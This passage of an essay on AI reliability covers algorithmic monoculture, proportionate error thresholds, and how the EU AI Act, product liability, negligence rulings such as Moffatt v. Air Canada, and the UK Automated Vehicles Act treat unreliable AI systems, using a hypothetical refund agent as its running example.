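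Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that when the number of places is fixed, so is the number of people left out. They apply this to lending as well as hiring, since lenders have roughly a set amount to lend. The ten-lender example avoids this problem only through an unstated assumption that there is money for extra loans. With fixed errors, 90 people can borrow, and with random errors all 100 can. If the lenders could afford only 90 loans between them, ten people would go without either way, and random errors would change only which ten.

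That is a good answer for a single round, but over ten years a fixed ranking could leave out the same ten people every time. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain experience or qualifications, and that a collection of different algorithms can also reject the same person year after year. Both points are fair, but neither counts against a lottery, which gives the losers a new chance in each draw.

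They also question Broome's theory. He offers little argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible, and fairness may instead require giving scarce goods to whoever has the strongest claim. This objection has the most force when someone knows who that is, and much less near the cut-off, where a slightly different model would have chosen someone else.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms can find good candidates whom a single one would overlook, although one algorithm that pooled all their information might do as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. But high overall welfare does little for a person who never gets hired. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated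 decisions, which would make lotteries harder to introduce but doesn't make them unfair.

None of this supports random refunds. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because a court should judge each defendant on the facts and not in competition with others. Refund claims should also be judged on the facts, since the shop can pay every valid one. An agent that approves a valid claim 60 percent of the time is withholding money from 40 percent of the people who are owed it, rather than holding a fair lottery. Hedden and Raghavan's reply doesn't apply here either, because it depends on scarcity. If ten shops used the same faulty agent, the same customers would be denied refunds at all ten, and nobody else would gain one.

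### As good as the people it replaces

People who ask how reliable an AI system has to be often start by comparing it with the humans who do the job now, which can be a surprisingly low standard.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Texas county that includes Houston. In each case, a magistrate decided whether to release a defendant without requiring cash. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, and different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under. Two runs of the kettle request would agree 52 percent of the time, although the runs involve an identical case and the magistrates' cases were only similar.

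These figures probably overstate how erratic the magistrates are. The magistrates refused release without cash in 82.5 percent of all cases, and two people refusing at random at that rate would agree about 71 percent of the time, so the matched cases were probably not typical. Some apparent inconsistency also came from gaps in the data. Depending on the magistrate, 2 to 33 percent of decisions fitted none of the simple rules that best described the rest. When the researchers checked a sample of these decisions against the hearing records, every one involved a recording error, a charge in another county, or a detail missing from the database. A program that used only the database would have treated those defendants more consistently because it lacked facts that mattered.

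Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, collect similar evidence about exams. In one study, 28 graders marked introductory programming work with a shared marking guide and showed almost no agreement, and individual graders were inconsistent when they re-marked the same work. In a British clinical exam for doctors, the strictness of the examiner changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Challen and Zilles built an AI examiner, so they have an interest in human examiners looking bad, but they conclude only that any examiner, human or AI, needs validation.

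Matching human performance is not enough to justify a system. If human graders barely agree, a school has reason to improve its grading, and an equally inconsistent AI grader would not do that. It also matters which people set the standard. Waymo's benchmark, for example, includes drunk drivers. Human errors are also more varied. A student who fails under a harsh examiner may get a kinder one next time, while a single AI examiner could fail her for the same bad reason at every attempt. Human errors are still not spread fairly, because, as Jain and colleagues point out, prejudice often directs them at the same groups.

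### Feasible or proportionate

Another standard requires a system to be as reliable as its makers can reasonably make it. Creel uses a version of this standard in later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. She holds that people shut out by a system can reasonably reject it if a feasible, low-cost alternative would shut out fewer. A shop can easily add ordinary code that compares the purchase date with the refund policy, so it has no good excuse for omitting that check.

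Feasibility alone is a poor guide to how reliable a system should be when the stakes are very high or very low. The best program anyone can build for flying passengers might still crash planes too often, and then nobody should use it. A film recommender can always be made slightly better, but at some point no viewer would think the improvement worth the effort.

A proportionate standard starts with the harm that a failure does and the chance that someone will catch it in time. Suppose people can accept at most a share t of decisions ending in an uncaught failure, and checks catch a share c of all failures. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

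f = t / (1 − c)

The limits in this table, one uncaught failure per 1,000 refund decisions and one per million drug doses, are only for illustration.

| Share of failures caught | Highest failure rate for refunds | Highest failure rate for drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Good checks can make a much less reliable system acceptable, but only if the checks work as well as their designers assume. In the experiments described earlier, people often accepted wrong answers from AI, and the AI's good record made some of them easier to mislead. A hospital that counts on nurses to catch 99 percent of bad doses should measure how many they really catch. If they catch 90 percent, ten times as many bad doses get through as the hospital planned.

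Choosing t is a moral judgment. Surveys of the risks people say they would tolerate can inform it but can't settle it. The formula doesn't account for who suffers the failures. A rate of one wrongful refusal in 1,000 is harder to justify if the refusals always fall on customers who write in broken English.

The proportionate standard seems the best of the three for setting a minimum, because it is the only one based directly on what failure does to people. The other two usefully supplement it. When a system meets the minimum, feasibility is a reason for its owner to still make cheap improvements. The human comparison matters most when nothing meets the minimum. If doctors miss more cases of a deadly disease than anyone would choose to accept, a program that misses fewer could be worth using while researchers look for something better.

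### Being right and being answerable

A system might pass all of these tests and still be wrong about a particular person. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) accepts reliabilism as an account of when to believe a system, but argues that reliability can justify believing an output without justifying what someone does with it. Durán later developed reliabilism for algorithms.

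A decision about a person's life needs more than consistent performance. The person must be able to challenge it, new facts must be able to overturn it, and someone must answer for it. Smart and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. Its scores may be accurate across 10,000 prisoners, but a prisoner can't tell the program about circumstances that make his own case different. Smart and colleagues conclude that institutions need to surround such a program with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures, and that the people who design and deploy it remain responsible for its failures.

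Language models seem to weaken part of this argument, because a customer can now argue with the refund agent and sometimes win. But models also give in to people who offer no evidence, so winning may show only persistence. An appeal should be decided on the facts by someone with the authority to reverse the decision. Sending it back to the same model is a poor substitute. If the model's error is systematic, it will repeat the refusal, and if the error is random, the second answer will be right only by chance.

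An appeal process doesn't excuse poor reliability either. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 30 valid claims a day, half of those customers appeal, and staff correct 90% of the refusals they review. On average, 16 or 17 people a day still lose their money, and they are probably the ones with the least time or confidence to complain.

### Who has to do what

Responsibility should follow knowledge and control, which the developer, the deployer and the user have in different amounts. The developer that supplies the refund agent's model knows how it tested the model and when the model changes, so it should tell the shop both. The shop, as the deployer, chooses the task, knows what its customers ask for, and can add checks or switch the agent off, so it has the main duty to make sure the agent is reliable enough for refunds. Smart and colleagues add that a model needs regular checks against the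 people it currently serves, because of drift.

Users' duties vary more. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program has the training to question it, and has some duty to do so if her employer gives her enough time. The customer with the kettle has no such training and didn't choose the agent. She should describe the fault honestly, but she has no duty to audit the shop's software.

These duties depend on honest disclosure, and a notice that AI can make mistakes discloses almost nothing. A useful statement gives the error rate, the number of cases checked, the conditions and the system version. The shop might report that in March, version 4 wrongly refused 12 of 1,000 valid claims that staff had rechecked, and that nine of the 12 were for gifts without a receipt. If the checks found no errors, the shop should report the upper limit on the error rate that the sample supports, not a rate of zero.

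A system's average results can hide poor results in particular uses. Across all the jobs Bommasani and colleagues studied, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that American guidelines commonly use as a warning level. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in about 11 percent of positions, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers recommend that auditors measure such differences for each position. The shop should likewise break down its error rate by type of claim.

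Disclosing a weakness also doesn't transfer the duty to the person who is told about it. A developer's warning gives a shop a reason to act, but a shop's warning does little to help its customers unless they can choose to have a person decide instead. If the shop knows that its agent refuses half of all valid claims for gifts without a receipt, it should send those claims to a member of staff.

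## What laws and courts require

Lawmakers and judges seldom use NIST's definition of reliability, but they have to specify the same three things: how well a system must perform, under which conditions, and for how long. They use four legal approaches. Regulation sets duties that a company must meet before and after it sells a system. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and negligence law makes people and companies pay for harm caused by carelessness. Britain uses a fourth approach for self-driving cars, comparing them with a good human driver.

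### Accuracy and consistency under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many regulated products. A shop's refund agent is not one of these. The shop has to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, but the Act doesn't regulate the agent's accuracy. It would if the shop let customers pay in instalments and had the agent assess their creditworthiness, because that is a high-risk use.

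The main rule for high-risk AI systems is *Article 15* of the EU AI Act. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must design it to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. They must state in the instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with it.

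Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before selling it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. For the credit agent, a threshold might be that it wrongly rejects at most 1 percent of creditworthy applicants, with 95 percent confidence. By the rule of three, about 300 representative test cases without a wrongful rejection would meet that threshold.

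Recital 74 of the EU AI Act ties the appropriate level of performance to a system's intended purpose, its conditions of use and the state of the art. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties themselves. The purpose and conditions are those the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents, and sales and promotional material. A company that advertises its agent as suitable for "every customer" would therefore struggle to defend a line in the manual that limits it to people with ten years of credit history.

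So the provider makes the first proposal about performance and conditions, and the authorities can challenge it. The period is the system's whole life.

### Are "appropriate" and "consistently" too vague?

The EU AI Act defines neither word. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues write in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) that organisations often struggle to turn the Act's abstract obligations into tests they can apply consistently, partly because the meaning of those obligations depends on context.

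The criticism that "appropriate" is too vague is only partly right. If a provider declares that its credit agent is 97 percent accurate and it achieves 90 percent in the declared conditions, the provider has a serious problem however the word is interpreted. Courts have also applied similar words, such as "reasonable", for centuries, because no legislator could list the right error rate for every product. But a company has to choose between 95 and 99 percent before any court has ruled, and a wrong choice could bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A provider can also honestly declare a low figure, and then only an authority's judgment that the figure is not appropriate could stop it.

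"Consistently" is harder to interpret because it can mean steady performance over time or the same answer for the same case. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently in its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which most naturally means that these must not decline over time. If the credit agent gives every creditworthy applicant a 90 percent chance of approval on each attempt, year after year, its accuracy is steady, yet the same person could get a different answer tomorrow. Article 9 covers this case better, since a credit check that changes its answer about the same applicant is hardly performing consistently for its purpose. No court can settle the question until the rules apply.

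Assessors could easily overlook the second meaning. To verify technical robustness, Buscemi and colleagues suggest methods including stress tests, drift monitoring, deliberately introduced faults, simulated attacks and calibration checks. They do not present the list as exhaustive, but it has no test that repeats the same input under the same conditions. An assessor could therefore complete every item without learning that the agent contradicts itself.

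Providers could fix this without any change to the Act by declaring pass^5, the chance that five runs of the same task all succeed, alongside average accuracy. The agent with a 90 percent chance of success for every applicant would have a pass^5 of 59 percent.

### The missing standards

European technical standards are supposed to make the Act's general terms concrete. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and submits those that accurately reflect the law for listing in the EU's Official Journal.

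The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed a deadline of April 2025 and its extension to August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

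Legislators then postponed the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

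EN 18286, the first standard to be ready, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't give the credit agent's maker a target for wrongful rejections.

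Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, once listed the two together as the second part of a larger standard on trustworthiness. Its *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026) lists the major standards in progress, but the only European one on accuracy is for computer vision. On 4 August, DIN, the German standards body, opened separate projects for an accuracy standard and a robustness standard. The accuracy standard appears in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

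CEN sent its logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, to its members for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late, and plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a CEN draft that bears on the testing duty in Article 9, went out for comment the same month. If an accuracy standard also took a year from comment to publication, its draft would have to go out by the beginning of December 2026 to be ready when the first high-risk rules apply. The Commission would still have to review the standard.

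Even standards that arrive on time might not specify how accurate a system must be. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It recommends general requirements for providers to show that their chosen thresholds are appropriate. This is sensible, since a credit check and a tumour detector need different error rates. But such standards will mostly improve how providers justify their thresholds, and someone will still have to decide whether those thresholds are good enough.

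The people who write the standards will therefore have considerable influence over how much unreliability the law tolerates. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed for more openness about the drafting of these standards.

### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with compensation for harm, including harm caused by a provider that complied with every rule. It replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, now clearly counts as a product, whether it comes on a disk or runs in the cloud. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

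A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts judge this objectively, by what the public at large may expect, so a nervous buyer's hopes or a survey in which people demand a hundredfold improvement would not be decisive. They consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after sale.

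The directive also extends the period for which a manufacturer is responsible. Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer still controls the product. A manufacturer whose update makes a safe car dangerous is therefore liable for the harm. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reached the market.

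It is harder to say how many errors make a product defective. Suppose a program misses 5 percent of tumours, and its manufacturer tells hospitals so. A missed tumour seriously harms the patient, but the public may not be entitled to expect a program that never misses one. Nor is the program defective just because a better one exists. The patient would have a much stronger case if the program missed 15 percent in ordinary hospital use. The test therefore works less well for errors that everyone expects at some rate than for failures that should never happen.

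The directive partly solves this with presumptions, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A robot lawnmower that runs over the foot of someone standing still would probably qualify, but a diagnostic program that misses a tumour might not, because its report looks ordinary even though it is wrong. Most errors by language models also look like ordinary output.

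A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. For AI, those rules could include Article 15, so the vague word "appropriate" could make it harder for injured people to win their cases and for companies to comply.

The customer with the faulty kettle can't use the directive to get her refund. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If the agent had instead told her the kettle was safe to keep using, and the kettle then set fire to her kitchen, she could claim against the kettle's manufacturer. To claim against the agent's manufacturer too, she would have to show that the agent was defective and that its advice helped cause the fire. The agent's manufacturer might reply that the directive does not treat information as a product, and she could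 answer that the defect was in the software that produced the information.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design to proceed, but not claims over the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so it did not show how well that distinction works.

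EU directives take effect through national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. If a country is late, a person there can't sue a private company under the directive itself, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The old rules will still apply to products that reached the market before the changeover. Claimants will therefore have to check when the product went on sale and what their country has enacted.

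### Negligence and wrong answers

The best-known ruling on an unreliable chatbot involved a situation much like the refund agent's. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the date on his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, excluded applications after travel. Air Canada refused him the discount, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

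In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal found for him on every point and awarded him 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

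Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for all the information there. A company must take reasonable care to make sure its statements are accurate and not misleading. The airline also could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

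Reasonable care is a standard for a company's conduct, so in principle a company can meet it and still make a mistake. But the tribunal had almost no evidence about Air Canada's precautions, because the airline provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The tribunal inferred a lack of care mainly from a single wrong answer, and did not ask how often the chatbot was wrong or how the airline had tested it. A company with good test records might have a better defence, though the case doesn't show how good the records would have to be. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

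A Georgia court decided a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had warned users about errors, the journalist had not believed the statement, and Walters had not shown any loss. On negligence, the court noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and did not accept that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is careless in itself.

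The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a similar view in a judgment reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and then promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise on the company's behalf. It also held that the company had to warn users clearly about the technology's limits and take the usual technical measures to improve accuracy, but did not have to guarantee correct answers. The court found that the company had met these duties and ruled against the user.

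These results are less contradictory than they look. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own policy, which the airline could easily have checked, and customers had good reason to believe it. The other two companies ran general chatbots that answered questions about the outside world and carried warnings. The shop is in the same position as Air Canada because it wrote its own refund policy.

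Singh and Singh (2022), in *Wasabi*, use older American cases to work out what courts expect of people who create risks. In one, Ford kept selling the Pinto after learning that the car's fuel tank could rupture in a collision. Singh and Singh conclude that liability depended on Ford's failure to follow the established practice of redesigning and retesting after a failed safety test, as well as on the accident. In another, a hunting club was liable when its hounds killed a neighbour's animals, especially as the hunters apparently knew the hounds had done such things before.

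Both cases suggest that a company's position becomes much worse once it knows about a fault. If a shop learns that its agent refuses half of all valid claims for gifts without a receipt, it can't defend the next refusal as an unforeseeable mistake. This gives shops a reason not to check their agents, because a shop that never checks has less to explain. In a third case, a company's directors escaped liability for illegal price-fixing because they had no reason to suspect it. Singh and Singh argue that being trustworthy includes finding out whether other people's interests are at risk. Courts can support this with a negligence standard, under which they consider what a careful company would have discovered as well as what the company knew.

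The kettle customer doesn't need to prove negligence if the agent refuses her valid claim. She can usually rely on her contract with the shop or on consumer law, and the shop then owes her the money however carefully it tested the agent. Negligence matters if the agent misleads her, for example by telling her that she has 60 days to return the kettle when the policy gives her 30. If she comes back on day 50, she has lost money, like Moffatt, because she believed the shop's own system. The shop would find it hard to show that it took reasonable care if no code compared the agent's answers with the policy.

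### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses human drivers as the benchmark for self-driving cars. The government can authorise a car only if the car can drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an "acceptably safe" standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. These terms are no more precise than "appropriate", and a separate statement of safety principles is meant to clarify them. Ministers must write the statement with the aim of making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer with the cars than without them.

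Self-driving cars could meet the second aim, making the roads safer, without meeting the first, being as safe as a careful and competent driver. Suppose that drivers as a whole have four injury crashes per million miles, and careful and competent drivers have two. Replacing typical drivers with cars that have three would meet only the second aim. The first aim is therefore stricter than the comparison behind Waymo's record, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

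The standard has long been part of British law, which defines careless driving as driving below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Magistrates can apply this to one driver at one junction, but it is much harder to turn into a number for a fleet, because official statistics do not record which miles were driven by careful people. Researchers could leave out crashes that involved drink, drugs, phones or speeding, but they would also need to estimate how far such drivers travelled, and the remaining crashes could still include careless moments by people who are usually careful.

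A fleet average would also miss predictable failures like Waymo's with school buses. A careful and competent driver stops for a school bus, however good her crash record. The standard seems best understood as covering both the overall crash rate and the car's behaviour in particular situations. The Act gives some support to this reading because it requires a low risk of traffic offences as well as safety.

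The government gathered evidence on the principles between June and September 2025, including on how to interpret the careful and competent standard. Under plans it announced that year, the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Until ministers settle the principles, manufacturers know that their cars must match careful and competent drivers, but not how to prove that they do.

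An authorisation covers specified places and circumstances, and these are the conditions under which the car must perform reliably. After approval, the company behind the car must make sure that it keeps meeting the test, and the government must monitor how authorised cars perform on the road.

### Process or result

The four approaches differ in whether they judge what a company did or what its system did.

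| Approach | Required performance | Conditions | Period | What decides a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy, performed consistently | Intended purpose, as instructions and advertising describe it | The system's lifecycle | Mostly process, with a declared result |
| Product liability | The safety people are entitled to expect | Reasonably foreseeable use | While the manufacturer controls the product, up to ten years for most claims | Result |
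| Negligence | What reasonable care would achieve | Situations where the company owes a duty of care | The time of the careless act or statement | Process, sometimes inferred from the result |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | At least the safety of a careful and competent driver | Authorised places and circumstances | As long as the authorisation lasts | Result, with continuing duties to monitor |

Authorities can apply rules about process before anyone suffers harm, and such rules are the only practical option when failures are too rare to count. But a company can complete every required step and still produce a bad system, for example if it follows a quality management standard that sets no level of accuracy. Rules about results avoid this problem and leave companies free to find the cheapest way to prevent failures. However, they often take effect only after an injury, and only if the victim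 can prove what happened.

The AI Act and product liability law are stronger together than either is alone. For example, if the Act required a provider to declare a pass^5 score, a court in a later product liability case could compare that score with how the system performed in use.

### Proving a failure that does not happen again

A claimant has to prove what the system did, why it fell short of the required standard, and how it caused her loss. When an AI system behaves inconsistently, the first of these is mainly what becomes harder to prove. Suppose a customer complains that a shop's AI agent promised her a refund, and the shop reruns her request 100 times without seeing the promise again. If the agent makes this mistake in 1 percent of runs, there is a 37 percent chance that it won't appear in 100 runs. The shop's test is therefore weak evidence against her, especially if the provider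 updated the model before the test.

The simplest solution is a record made at the time. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so nobody had to get the chatbot to repeat it. An emailed refusal would be equally good evidence for the kettle customer. A record is harder to get when the failure is an action, such as a car's sudden swerve, or when only the company has the record.

The Product Liability Directive makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The recitals mention machine learning as an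 example of such complexity. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, and the claimant doesn't have to reproduce the failure.

In 2022 the Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

Claimants may also be able to use evidence of failures that happened to other people. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator as defective if it came from a series with a potential defect, without proof that the individual device had the fault. The same argument could extend to software, because every copy of a version contains the same code. A claimant could then rely on evidence that version 4 of a program sometimes gives dangerous doses, even if the error in her own case never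 recurs. But the court stressed how vulnerable patients with these implants are, and judges might not extend its reasoning to less dangerous products. The claimant would also still have to show that a wrong dose caused her injury.

One new European rule depends partly on whether an AI system's output can be reproduced. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council extended the ban to systems not designed to make such images if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A single image that nobody can produce again would presumably not meet this test. But an outcome with a one in 1,000 chance per attempt has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, so regulators will have to decide how many attempts count.

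The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and companies must generally keep them for at least six months. According to CEN's draft logging standard, the aim is to reconstruct how a system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it was working as the version on the market should and within its intended purpose. If the possible harm is irreversible, the draft would require companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source.

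Keeping logs for that longer period would close a serious gap in the evidence available to injured people. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A patient may not discover for a year or more that a program missed her tumour, and a company that deletes its logs after six months may have nothing left to disclose by then.

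These rules don't cover the refund agent's logs because the agent is not a high-risk system. The shop still has good reason to keep each customer's messages, the agent's replies, its database search results and the model version. Without these records, the shop could answer a customer's screenshot with little more than the claim that its agent doesn't usually make that mistake.
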